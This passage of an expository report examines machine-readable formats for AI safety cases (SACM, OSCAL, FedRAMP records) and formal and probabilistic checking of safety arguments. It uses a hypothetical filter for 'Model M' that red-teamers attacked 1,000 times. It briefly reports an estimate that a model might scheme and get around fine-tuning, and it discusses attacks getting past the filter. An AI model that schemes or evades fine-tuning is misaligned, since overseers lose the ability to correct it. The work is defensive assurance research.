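| `expires` | A date, and the parts of the system whose replacement ends the claim early |
| `file`, `date` | Where the log is, and when the test took place |
| `model`, `filter` | The versions that the testers attacked |
| `attempts`, `failures` | The result, as numbers and not as a sentence |
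| `type`, `from`, `to` | The kind of link, and the two things that it connects |
| `reasoning` | Why the evidence is enough |
| `counter` | Whether the link counts against its target |

D1 challenges only L1, the link from the log to the claim. The log may be accurate, and the filter may block 99% of harmful requests, but if D1 is right, the log is poor evidence of that rate. With only 50 independent attacks, as in the earlier calculation, the log couldn't support C1 even if it showed no failures. The owner would then have to order a new test or withdraw the claim.

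The `reasoning` field is optional in most formats, and authors in a hurry will leave it empty. Without it, a reader of the file can't tell that the claim depends on a 95% confidence level. The 99% figure appears in both `text` and `threshold`, so someone could change one and forget the other.

### OSCAL, a set of formats for controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) for a different purpose, to record which controls a system should have and whether they work. A control is a requirement for a safeguard or procedure, such as "keep a log of every access to customer data".

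OSCAL's formats fall into three layers, which cover the controls, how a system implements them, and how someone assesses them. The table follows the description in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) and uses M's filter as the example.

| Layer | Format | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Catalogue | A library of controls | "A filter screens harmful requests", among hundreds of others |
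| Controls | Profile | The controls that apply in one setting | The 40 that apply to models offered through an API |
| Implementation | Component definition | How a tool or part implements a control | Filter 3.2 screens every request before it reaches M |
| Assessment | Assessment plan | What someone will test, when and against what | 1,000 attempts in November, with a threshold of 99% |
| Assessment | Assessment results | Values, times and a finding for each control | 996 blocked, "satisfied" |
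| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | The repairs that failed controls need | Nothing for this control |

OSCAL also has a format for a system security plan, which describes how a whole system implements its controls. The files refer to each other, so a program can trace a failed control to the component responsible, or find every control that relies on a given component.

OSCAL can record that M's filter satisfied its control, but it has no counterpart to SACM's inference from one claim to another, and this can change a decision. Suppose the assessment plan requires an observed block rate of at least 99%. M's filter passes because it blocked 99.6% of the attempts. With ten failures it would have blocked exactly 99% and still passed, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 1.7%, which is too high to support C1. The test supports C1 only if there are four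 failures or fewer. The developer could fix the control by requiring the upper bound to be below 1%, but only if someone had thought about what the test is supposed to show.

A system can also satisfy every control in a profile and still be dangerous if whoever chose the controls overlooked a hazard. This weakness of rule-following led other industries to adopt safety cases. A safety case should include the claim that these controls are enough for this system, and like any other claim, it needs support and can have defeaters. OSCAL and SACM still work well together. M's developer could keep the test result in OSCAL and reference it from E1 in SACM, so the engineers who run the tests would never need to learn SACM.

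### A trial of OSCAL for AI systems

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried to make OSCAL carry some of these reasons. Their subject is compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document risks, data quality, accuracy and much else. They added 16 properties, which are named fields that an author can attach to a control:

- `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold` and `severity` define the check and how serious a failure is;
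- `lifecycle_phase`, `enforcement_mode`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window` and `target_type` define when and how the check runs, and on what;
- `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `policy_id` and `objective_id` link the check to the risk that it addresses and to the organisation's policies;
- `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `threshold_justification` and `stakeholder_consultation_ref` record why the threshold is acceptable.

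The last of these groups is the closest to a safety argument, because an author has to write down where a number came from. An auditor can read that explanation and disagree with it, but it is text attached to a control, with no field for a reply. In SACM, the auditor could record the objection as its own entry.

In the system described by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, a compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file and the developer adds a few lines to the training script. When the script runs, software calculates each measure and compares it with the threshold. Depending on `enforcement_mode`, a failure produces a log entry, a warning or a halt. Other software records the libraries in use, the hardware, the carbon emissions and hashes of the data. The system saves the results as OSCAL files, which the researchers checked against NIST's official schema, which defines a valid file's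 required and optional fields. If a control fails, the software also writes a plan of action with an open item for it.

They tried this on two systems. The first was a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records from a public German dataset, with five controls. Four passed. The fifth compared how often different age groups received favourable outcomes, and the ratio was 0.286 when the control required more than 0.50. To reduce gender bias, they gave each record in gender group g with outcome y the weight

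w = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y)

which is how common that combination would be if gender and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the trained model, the gap between men's and women's approval rates was 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy was 79.5%. The age disparity remained, because the weights dealt only with gender, and the plan of action kept an open item for it. This is how such a record should work, since the failure stayed visible after the rest had passed.

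The gender control shows that checking a file against a schema doesn't establish whether its results are right. In Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' table of results, the ratio between the groups' favourable outcome rates in the training data is 0.818, which passes a threshold of 0.80. In their text, the rates are 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which gives a ratio of 0.787 and would fail. They don't explain the difference, which may come from using different subsets of the data. Either number would be valid under NIST's schema, because the schema describes only the form of a result.

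The second system finds 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. Here Cilla Ugarte and colleagues used a model that someone else had trained, as a hospital might. The software produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, but they don't report the scores.

Both trials show that the files can be produced with little change to the code, but not that they help anyone. No auditor used them, nobody compared the effort with writing a report by hand, and the 40–70% saving in compliance costs cited in the paper comes from earlier work on financial regulation. Neither system was a language model. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave language models to future work and exclude the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats separately. A control such as "gives no material help with cyberattacks" also lacks the clear measure that "accuracy above 70%" has. The first author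 founded the company that develops the software, as the paper discloses, although anyone can inspect the code. The researchers also acknowledge that the public would need a separate human-readable version.

### What FedRAMP requires

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. According to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), NIST and FedRAMP began work on OSCAL in 2018 and received the first submissions in 2022. FedRAMP made a "fresh start" in 2024, shut the effort down in 2025, and left OSCAL to industry in 2026. This history complicates the account by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, who present FedRAMP as proof that OSCAL works at scale and write that it mandates OSCAL for all authorisations.

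FedRAMP's current rules, launched on 24 June 2026, require machine-readable files, but mostly in FedRAMP's own formats. FedRAMP (2026) requires a JSON file that is valid against the schema whenever a rule comes with one. OSCAL still appeared in a preview of the rules published in May, which would have required federal agencies' own tools to read and write both OSCAL and JSON.

The main document is the Security Decision Record, which replaces the traditional system security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires it in both human-readable and JSON form. For each rule, the provider must explain how it follows the rule, or why it doesn't and what risk this creates for customers. The provider must also give grounds for believing that the measure is appropriate and that it is in place and working. An independent assessor checks both claims, and the record includes the provider's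 replies to the assessor's comments.

This is closer to an argument than a list of passes and fails is. For M, the 1,000 attempts would help show that the filter works, and a separate entry would have to explain why a filter is an appropriate defence against people who want help with cyberattacks. But the record is organised by rule and has no top claim that the service as a whole is secure. A provider could also meet the schema with thin answers, because at its top level the version FedRAMP published in June requires only a link to the package overview and the entries for the rules.

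The dates depend on the type of certification. FedRAMP has an older type, Rev5, which developed around long written documents, and a newer one, 20x, which relies on automated checks.

| Security Decision Record in both forms | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| New certifications | From 4 July 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Existing certifications | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 August 2027 |
| Grace period ends | At the first independent assessment begun after 1 January 2027 | At the first independent assessment begun after 1 August 2027 |

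The requirement covers Classes B to D, which correspond to low, moderate and high security needs. Class A, the pilot level, has lighter rules. For 20x services, FedRAMP also asks for automated checks of each Key Security Indicator. An indicator is a short statement of a security goal, such as restricting network traffic. Class C services need at least two automated methods for each indicator, and Class D services need at least four.

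FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to use automation to keep human-readable and machine-readable certification data consistent whenever they supply both. Providers must also keep dated snapshots for as long as the certification lasts, and list the version and last update of every policy they include. An AI developer could adopt the last two requirements immediately with a shared folder and a spreadsheet.

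FedRAMP has gone further in using machine-readable formats for its own rules than for providers' documents. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that only the machine-readable version of the rules is authoritative and that the readable version on FedRAMP's website is for reference. This can work for rules because FedRAMP writes each one as a short statement of what a provider must do. But a safety case contains judgements that someone has to defend, and it would be odd for an executive to sign a JSON file.

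Providers didn't welcome the change. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) reports that a significant majority of comments on the first proposal raised deep concerns about its complexity, and that nearly everyone asked for more time. More than 500 services had Rev5 certifications, and their owners had invested for years in manually written documents. In March 2026, FedRAMP therefore planned to require comprehensive machine-readable data only from Rev5's highest class. The other classes would provide mostly plain text, with some structured data. The June rules seem stricter than that plan, at least for the Security Decision Record. FedRAMP also declined to build any software for providers, because that would have required a budget increase of three to five times or more and taken several years.

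The objections are good evidence that converting an old archive is expensive, but weaker evidence about AI safety cases, because few AI developers have such an archive yet. A developer that labels its claims from the start would avoid most of that cost.

### Is there a common schema for AI safety cases?

There doesn't appear to be a standard machine-readable format designed for AI safety arguments. SACM can represent an AI safety case as well as any other, but it has no fields for things like a model's version, its capabilities or how much effort testers spent attacking it. Machine-readable versions of GSN, including the one from fortiss, have the same gap. The 16 properties from Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do cover AI, but they describe controls, and so far they are one team's proposal. That team suggests that NIST could publish an official OSCAL profile for AI, or that the drafters of prEN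 18286, a European standard being prepared for the AI Act, could adopt a machine-readable format. Nothing their paper cites shows that either body has committed to doing so.

In a related project, NIST has been drafting control overlays for AI systems since 2025. These adapt its general catalogue of security controls to uses such as AI agents. An overlay is much like an OSCAL profile, so it should be easy to publish as one. The overlays concern security, such as preventing someone from tampering with a model, so a developer could follow them all without arguing that the model itself is safe to release.

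It is unclear whether the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set a schema. It could set standards for tests or safeguards and let developers write up the results however they like. FedRAMP took eight years to get from its first work on OSCAL to its present rules, even though it started with an established catalogue of controls. AI developers don't yet agree on what a safety case for a frontier model has to contain, so a detailed schema now would probably lock in the wrong fields. A short schema covering identifiers, types of link, status, versions and expiry would be less risky, because those fields are useful whatever the argument is. Until someone publishes a schema, developers can use SACM's names for the parts of the argument and OSCAL for the test results, so that they have less to convert later.

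## What a computer can and cannot check in a safety argument

Once Model M's safety case is structured data, a program can check it for problems ranging from an empty field to a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. The more demanding checks require the author to write more of the case as numbers and formulas. Even these checks use only what is in the file, so they can't show whether M's testers were as skilled as real attackers.

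| Check | What someone has to formalise first | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The fields are complete | A list of required fields | A claim with no owner |
| The links work and don't form circles | Identifiers and types of link | Support from a claim that no longer exists, or a claim that supports itself |
| The evidence is present and in date | File locations, versions, and dates in one format | A missing log, or a test of an older filter |
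| The claims don't contradict each other | Quantities, units and comparisons | Two claims that can't both be true |
| The conclusion follows from the premises | The claims as formulas, and the rule that connects them | A premise that the argument needs but doesn't list |
| Confidence in the premises is high enough | A probability for each premise | A conclusion that sounds more certain than its premises allow |

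### Fields, links, dates and contradictions

A computer can check for missing fields using only a schema. M's JSON file would fail a schema that requires an owner for every claim, because only C1 has one. But the file would pass if its author entered "to be confirmed" as the owner of the other two claims, because the schema checks only that the field is filled in.

A program finds circular reasoning by starting at each claim, following the links to whatever supports it, and reporting an error if it arrives back where it began. Suppose someone challenges A1, the assumption about the testers' skill, and the author replies that anyone who got past such a strong filter four times must be skilled. The claim that the filter is strong is C1, which depends on A1, so the argument is now circular. The program detects this only if the reply refers to C1 by its label. If the author instead adds "our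 filter is very strong" as a new claim with a new label, the links don't form a circle and the program misses the problem.

To check the evidence, a program can open the log, count 1,000 attempts and 4 failures, and compare the filter version in the log with the one in the claim. It can also compare the expiry date with today's date if everyone uses the same date format, since "02/11/2026" means 2 November in the UK and 11 February in the US. It can't determine whether the 1,000 attempts are rewordings of the same 50 attacks unless the log records which attack each attempt came from.

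Contradictions are harder to find because a program needs to know that two claims are about the same quantity. C2 says that the developer closes any discovered gap within 7 days. Suppose another chapter says that every filter update goes through at least 14 days of testing before release. Let g be the days needed to close a gap and u the days needed to release an update:

g ≤ 7, u ≥ 14, g ≥ u

No values of g and u satisfy all three formulas, and a solver (software that searches for such values) would report this immediately. It would find no conflict without the third formula, which requires that closing a gap take at least as long as releasing an update. An engineer might leave that formula out because it is so obvious to her.

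This check should come before any check of the conclusion, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A proof tool given those three formulas could derive both that M is safe and that it isn't.

### Does the conclusion follow?

In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies", M's whole argument is short:

```
Premises    C1, C2, C3, A1
Rule        C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ A1 → C0
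Step 1      C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ A1     from the four premises
Step 2      C0                    from step 1 and the rule
```

The check passes. If the author deletes A1 from the premises, step 1 fails and the tool reports the failure. This is useful in a large safety case, where someone might remove an assumption without knowing which steps rely on it.

As in the earlier proof of C1, the check still passes if A1 is false, because the tool works out only what would follow if every premise were true. To change the result, somebody has to find out about the testers and then delete A1 or add a premise that contradicts it.

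The tool doesn't check whether the rule is true either. The rule would be wrong if all four premises were true and C0 were false, which could happen because someone who sends enough harmful requests will probably get one through. If the author replaced the rule with "C3 → C0", meaning that M is safe because the tested system is the deployed one, the tool would still derive C0, from C3 alone.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), the safety researcher Patrick Graydon asks whether formal arguments are "a solution in search of a problem". He distinguishes formal fallacies, which are still visible if you replace every term with a meaningless symbol, from informal ones, which depend on what the words mean. A textbook he cites lists eight formal fallacies, including circular arguments and incompatible premises. A computer can find these, but it can't tell when an argument uses one word in two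 senses. Graydon's example is a short program containing the facts that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The program derives that Desert Bank is next to a river, which follows logically even though "bank" means a financial institution in the first fact and the side of a river in the second.

M's case could contain the same mistake. In C1, "harmful requests" means whatever the testers tried. If most of their attempts were about drugs and explosives, C1 could be true of those attempts and still give almost no evidence about cyberattacks, which C0 is about.

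### Isabelle/SACM and the Tokeneer entry system

Real safety cases contain a few statements that people can prove and many that they can't. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes an extension to Isabelle that lets one document hold both the proofs and the argument that uses them.

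The author writes claims, links and evidence in a small language based on SACM. Claims can be written in plain English and can include links to definitions, theorems or other claims. Isabelle checks that each link's target exists and is of the right type. While the author types, Isabelle reports errors such as an inference with no target, a reference to a claim that doesn't exist, or a piece of evidence where a claim belongs. If an element fails, everything that refers to it fails too. This can show which parts of the argument rely on a proof that no longer works. The author can also record who carried out a proof, when, and with which version of the software.

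*Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) keeps the claims outside Isabelle's logic, because putting the argument inside it would leave no room for informal reasoning. Isabelle therefore fully checks the proofs that serve as evidence, but it checks only the fields and links of the argument around them.

The test case was Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure area. It reads a visitor's token, usually checks a fingerprint, and then unlatches the door. The original developers wrote a formal specification of it, and it passed an independent assessment at level 5 of the seven levels in the Common Criteria, a security standard. It had to meet six security requirements:

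| Requirement | In plain words | Result in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| SFR1 | The latch is unlocked only for someone with valid credentials, or by a guard | Proved |
| SFR2 | The latch unlocks automatically only close to the user's permitted hours | Not proved |
| SFR3 | An alarm sounds whenever the door or latch is insecure | Proved |
| SFR4 | The system loses no audit data without raising an alarm | Left for later |
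| SFR5 | Certain audit records always come after certain others | Left for later |
| SFR6 | Settings change only while an administrator is logged on | Proved |

Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 variables and 38 main operations. They then proved that the user and administrator operations preserve a set of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. For SFR1, they worked backwards from an unlocked latch to what must have been true just before. Only two operations can unlock a locked latch. One lets in a user who has passed the checks and removed the token, and the other is an administrator's override. In both cases the invariants guarantee valid credentials.

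Completing the proof required conditions that the original specification lacked. One is that whenever the system is ready to admit someone, it has either a valid fingerprint or an authorisation certificate. The original developers knew some invariants were missing but thought adding them would take a long time and bring little extra assurance. The omission didn't make the specification wrong, but the original security argument passed its assessment with the gap in it, which is some evidence that formal proof can reveal what an argument depends on.

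SFR2 shows that a formula can also be wrong for its purpose. In the operation that the original formula describes, the system's internal clock never moves, so a condition about time holds trivially. Proving the formula would have shown nothing about real visits. To cover those, Foster and colleagues would have had to include the step that updates the clock, which needs a longer proof.

They say that safety cases can never be fully formalised because every proof is about a model, and people have to judge whether the model matches the real system. The year before, Nemouchi and colleagues had written "rarely" instead of "never". To show by proof that Tokeneer meets a requirement, someone needs to establish three things:

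- the formal model describes the real system correctly;
- the formula means the same as the written requirement;
- the formula is true of the model.

Isabelle can check only the last. In the published file for SFR1, the claim that the formula matches the requirement has the status `assumed`, and a person has to review it.

SFR3 shows what that review involves. In English, an alarm sounds whenever the door or latch is insecure, but in the formula it sounds if the latch is locked, the door is open and a set time has passed. The proof is correct whether or not the two versions agree. They agree if "insecure" means "open for too long", but a security manager might not accept an open door for even ten seconds.

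The file for SFR1 also shows how little the checks on links catch. In the diagram of the argument, the verified formula supports the claim that Tokeneer meets the requirement, but in the file the link appears to run the other way. Isabelle reported no errors, presumably because a link between two claims is well formed in either direction. The file containing the proof is also dated five days before anyone began defining the formula it proves. Someone probably started the file earlier for other proofs, but the tool couldn't have flagged the mismatch, because it stores dates as plain text.

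All the proofs are about Tokeneer's specification, so a complete case would also have to show that the program running the door meets that specification. Proofs like these aren't possible for a filter like M's, because nobody has specified "harmful request" precisely enough. The evidence for C1 therefore has to come from tests.

### Calculating confidence in M's case

If a premise comes from tests, the most anyone can say is that it is probably true. Suppose someone judges each of M's four premises to be 95% likely. An executive might then assume that C0 is 95% likely too, but the chance that all four hold is lower:

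```
Whatever the dependence:    P(all four) ≥ 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80
If they are independent:    P(all four) = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81
```

The lower bound works because the chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than the sum of the four separate chances. The two are equal only if no two premises are ever false together. In practice some would be, since poor testers would make A1 false and C1 less likely. Such overlap raises the chance that all four premises hold, to at most 95%.

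Both figures give only the chance that the premises are true. If the rule linking them to C0 is wrong, C0 can be false even when every premise is true. The simplest remedy is to treat the rule as a fifth premise with its own probability. If that probability is 90%, the lower bound on C0 falls to 70%, and the figure under independence falls to about 73%. A number like 90% is hard to justify, though, because the developer can test the filter but has no comparable test for the rule, so challenging the rule is left to an auditor.

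The 95% for C1 describes how often the method used in M's test gives a correct upper bound on the failure rate, not the probability that C1 is true. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. If all failure rates were equally likely, the log makes C1 about 97% probable, provided that the attempts were independent and resembled real requests. Someone who expected a worse filter would get a lower probability from the same log.

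### Assurance 2.0 and a cyber safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of calculation on a published safety case template for arguing that a frontier AI model cannot cause unacceptable cyber risk. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International.

Assurance 2.0 has three stages. In the first, the author builds an argument whose steps are deductive as far as possible, and people judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat each lowest claim as true. In the second, critics search for defeaters. In the third, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it. Under this rule, M's top claim would be unsupported until the developer resolved D1, the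 concern that the testers kept rewording the same attacks.

Barrett and colleagues expanded a part of the template about new kinds of cyberattack, with invented details. The claim was that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within 7 days. It rested on three others:

- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day;
- staff update the safety case within 5 more days;
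- the developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false.

The conclusion follows only if these activities happen one after another without delay. Assurance 2.0 calls this further claim a side-claim and requires the author to state it. Each of the three lower claims also has a side-claim about its evidence, for example that a drill resembles a real emergency. Stating side-claims would have improved M's case, where the implication had no number of its own.

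They assumed probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims, given their evidence. Even if all the side-claims were certain, the chance that all three hold would be about 43% under independence, with a lower bound of 30%. With doubts about the side-claims included, the results were 20% and zero. (Barrett and colleagues write that the lower bound also assumes independence, but it doesn't.)

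They then asked how certain each of the seven parts would have to be for 95% confidence in the conclusion:

1 − 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.993

So each part needs to be about 99.3% certain, and assuming the parts are independent gives nearly the same answer. With 100 parts, each would need to be 99.95% certain. It is hard to imagine anyone being that confident that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day.

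The method can also penalise authors for making assumptions explicit. If M's author noticed that C0 depends on the filter staying switched on, and added this as a fifth premise at 95%, the lower bound would drop from 80% to 75%, even though the old case relied on the same premise without stating it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, but two assessors could then reach different results from the same case. Barrett and colleagues mention a sounder remedy, which is to support one claim with several different arguments. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to establish a claim, the chance that at least one does is 96%.

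### Where the probabilities came from

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to estimate probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel did up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less.

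The panel first answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched what happened better than the site's own forecasts did. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repeats, the results usually varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

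The small variation shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. Seven different doubts, from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators, all came out at around two thirds, which is also suspicious. A newer model might do better, but forecasting world events is a different skill from judging a safety argument. The 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the main calculation didn't come from the panel, so the two parts of the study are not connected.

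Barrett and colleagues concluded that reliable numbers are hard to get but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers only for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to work on next. Many practitioners are more sceptical. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 people had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Comparison seems the right use for M too. The difference between 80% and 75% means little, but the calculation shows that a doubtful rule can matter as much as a doubtful premise.

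### Is formal checking worth the effort?

Graydon and Rushby disagree about how much of a safety argument a computer should check. According to Graydon, Rushby argued in 2010 that authors should express whatever parts they can in logic, so that experts have more time for the parts that need judgement. By 2013 Rushby had gone further, writing that evaluating an argument should largely become calculation. With a proof tool, an evaluator could remove an assumption and see what fails. Rushby cited the subtle flaws that theorem provers had found in his own proofs as evidence that people miss logical errors.

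Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, notes that formal demonstrations have caveats of their own. He had also called his proposals deliberately speculative and asked for experiments to test them. Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the literature he surveyed who openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis.

That survey covered 20 papers on formal safety and security arguments. Graydon found no substantial evidence in any of them that formal arguments help, or even that the errors they would prevent are common. The best data came from an earlier review, in which William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. The largest groups were 16 cases of reasons that didn't suit the claim and 10 of ambiguous language. None of the 45 was strictly a formal fallacy. Three arguments are a small sample, and their authors may already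 have removed any formal errors, but the result suggests that a proof checker would have missed most of what was wrong.

Graydon also rejects the idea that experts could review only the informal parts. Suppose a formal premise states how long a program takes to run, based on tests in which nothing interrupted it. Only someone who sees where the argument uses that figure can tell whether interruptions matter. Fewer people can read a formal argument than an informal one, because managers and mechanical engineers often haven't studied logic. If they misunderstand the case, they may cause more safety errors than the proof checker finds.

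Assurance 2.0 partly answers this objection because its deductive steps are meant to be written in ordinary language. A manager can understand a step such as "these activities happen one after another without delay" and disagree with it. But Graydon wanted evidence on whether deductive arguments catch more errors, and making the steps readable doesn't provide it.

He proposed several experiments. In one, some volunteers would look for both formal and informal fallacies in an argument while others looked only for informal ones. This would measure how much time automatic checking saves and how many formal errors people miss. Other experiments would measure how long it takes to formalise an argument and how well different readers understand the result. Neither Foster and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues made such a comparison. The Tokeneer study shows that proof can expose missing conditions,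 but these were gaps in a software specification, and nobody measured whether a careful reader would have found them with less effort. The case studies of Trusta don't settle the question either, because its own developers ran them.

The evidence favors Graydon, but his objections apply mainly to proof checking. Checks on fields, links and dates take very little effort once the data exists, and they don't make the argument harder to read. M's author should also write down the rule, because a reader who sees "C1 and C2 and C3 and A1 imply C0" can start to doubt it. A proof tool would add almost nothing to a two-step derivation. Rushby's case is much stronger for an argument with several hundred claims, where a person could easily overlook a missing premise.

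## Keeping the human-readable and machine-readable versions in agreement

If the prose and the data in a safety case differ, a release check or proof tool may pass an argument that nobody approved.

Suppose the prose version of M's case reads "the filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests in our tests", and an engineer encodes this as `block_rate >= 0.99`, which drops the words "in our tests". The prose claim covers only the 1,000 test attempts, so the log alone can prove it. Most people would read the encoded claim as covering every harmful request that M receives, and that broader claim also depends on A1, the assumption about the testers' skill. Neither claim implies the other, because a filter could block 99.6% of test attempts and 97% of real attacks, or the reverse. The engineer could keep the qualification by adding a field such as `"measuredOn": "E1"`.

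Experts make similar slips. In *Safety Case Notations*, NASA's Holloway wrote one argument about a control system as a GSN diagram and in five text forms. The ordinary prose version first says that all identified hazards have been "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". A paragraph later, it says "identified or sufficiently mitigated", which is true of any identified hazard, mitigated or not. In the most code-like form, the claim that a catastrophic hazard has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year is just the label `H2OK`. Holloway shortened the labels on purpose, but a reader who had only that form would not know the figure.

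### Three ways to maintain two versions

| Arrangement | Who edits what | How the versions come to disagree | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated from the data | Authors edit the data, and nobody edits the text | Someone corrects the text by hand, or the template omits a field | Generate the text again and compare it with the published copy |
| Data extracted from the text | Authors edit the text, and a person or program updates the data | The extraction drops a qualification, or nobody repeats it after an edit | Compare the dates of the two versions, then restate the data in prose |
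| Two versions maintained separately | Writers edit the text, and engineers edit the data | One team makes a change and the other doesn't | Compare the versions claim by claim, using the labels |

The first arrangement needs a template. Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, suggest sentence patterns for people who write arguments as text, and a program could fill in the same patterns. For C1, the result would be something like this:

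> We conclude from the log of 1,000 test attempts that the filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests to M 1.0, assuming that the testers were as skilled as real attackers.

Heavner and Holloway recommend stating each assumption once, at the highest claim it applies to, because repetition may make readers more confident than the argument justifies. A carelessly written program would print assumption A1 under every claim that depends on it.

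Generated text is stiff, and editors will want to improve it. Any changes they make to the published document are lost the next time the program generates it, so corrections have to go into the data. It also helps to know who wrote each part. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes AssureNote, a web tool for shared GSN arguments that automatically records who edited each element.

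Extraction suits a team that already has a long document and wants to keep writing prose. It is easiest when the prose follows fixed rules. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) uses structured prose, which labels each part of the argument so that someone can turn it into a GSN diagram. But the target format can lose information. Converting a GSN argument for Trusta, Chen and colleagues' tool for checking arguments with solvers, involves moving assumptions into the descriptions of other nodes. A1 would become a few words inside C1, and a program could no longer list it.

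Teams probably end up maintaining two versions separately because it needs no new software. This is tolerable for a case as short as M's. For a case with several hundred claims, a sensible approach is to extract the data once, check it carefully, and generate all later text from it.

### Naming an authoritative version

The first page of the document and a field in the file should both name the authoritative version, in case the two disagree. Suppose the document requires the filter to block 99.9% of test attempts, the file requires 99%, and a new test finds 99.4%. If nobody has said which version counts, the developer can cite whichever one the filter meets.

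The authoritative version doesn't have to be the one that authors edit. M's authors could edit a JSON file, generate a document from it and have an executive sign the document. The signed document would then be authoritative until the next approval, and it could include an identity hash of the file that produced it. This seems the best choice for a safety case, because a person has then read the authoritative version and agreed to defend it.

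An auditor who finds a conflict should do the following:

1. Record both wordings, with their dates and versions, before anyone edits them.
2. Treat the authoritative wording as the developer's claim, and test the evidence against it.
3. Find out who relied on the other wording. If the release check used 99%, earlier releases may have gone out below the approved threshold.
4. Ask the claim's owner which wording is right and why, and treat the claim as unsupported until there is an answer.
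5. Check more claims, since whatever let this conflict through has probably let others through.

The owner shouldn't simply copy the authoritative wording over the other, because the authoritative wording may be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' case study of a warehouse trolley, for example, the prose gives the force on the goods during braking as "less than 0.5 N". The language model translated this as `friction_force < 0.5`, but the final formula, after human adjustment, is `Fm <= 0.5`. Elsewhere in the argument the goods weigh 1 kg and the trolley decelerates at up to 0.5 m/s², so the force can be exactly 0.5 N, which makes the formula right and the prose slightly wrong. The conclusion that the goods won't slide still holds, because the shelf can hold them against more than 0.5 N. But nobody seems to have corrected the sentence, and in another argument the boundary might matter.

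### A round-trip test

When the person who encoded the claims compares the two versions, the check is weak because she knows what each field was supposed to mean. In a round-trip test, someone who has never seen the original turns the data back into prose.

1. Choose the claims. Take all of those directly below the top claim and a random sample of the rest.
2. Remove the `text` field and any comments, which would give away the answer.
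3. Give the remaining fields and links to a person who knows the subject but hasn't read the document, and ask her to write each claim as a sentence.
4. Have a second person compare her sentences with the originals. He should look at what the claim is about, which cases it covers, the number, the comparison ("less than" or "at most"), the conditions and the time limit.
5. Correct the data or the original for every difference in meaning, and repeat the test on those claims with a new reader.

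For M, the results might look like this:

| Original prose | Data | Restated prose | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests in our tests | `block_rate >= 0.99` | The filter blocks at least 99% of harmful requests | The limit to tests has gone |
| The developer closes any discovered gap within 7 days | `gap_days <= 7` | No gap stays open for more than 7 days | A gap could exist for months before anyone discovers it |
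| The tested system is the deployed one | `tested_hash == deployed_hash` | The tested and deployed files are identical | The file may contain the model but not the filter |

All three restatements are reasonable readings of the data, so the encoding is at fault. A sample will usually reveal a common problem. If 10 of 200 encoded claims have lost a qualification, a random sample of 30 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of them.

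The test has two limitations. A knowledgeable reader may fill in missing words from common sense, so it helps to tell her to write only what the fields support. The test also starts from the data, so it can't find claims that nobody encoded. To find those, someone has to read the prose and mark every sentence that makes a claim but has no label.

### What language models add

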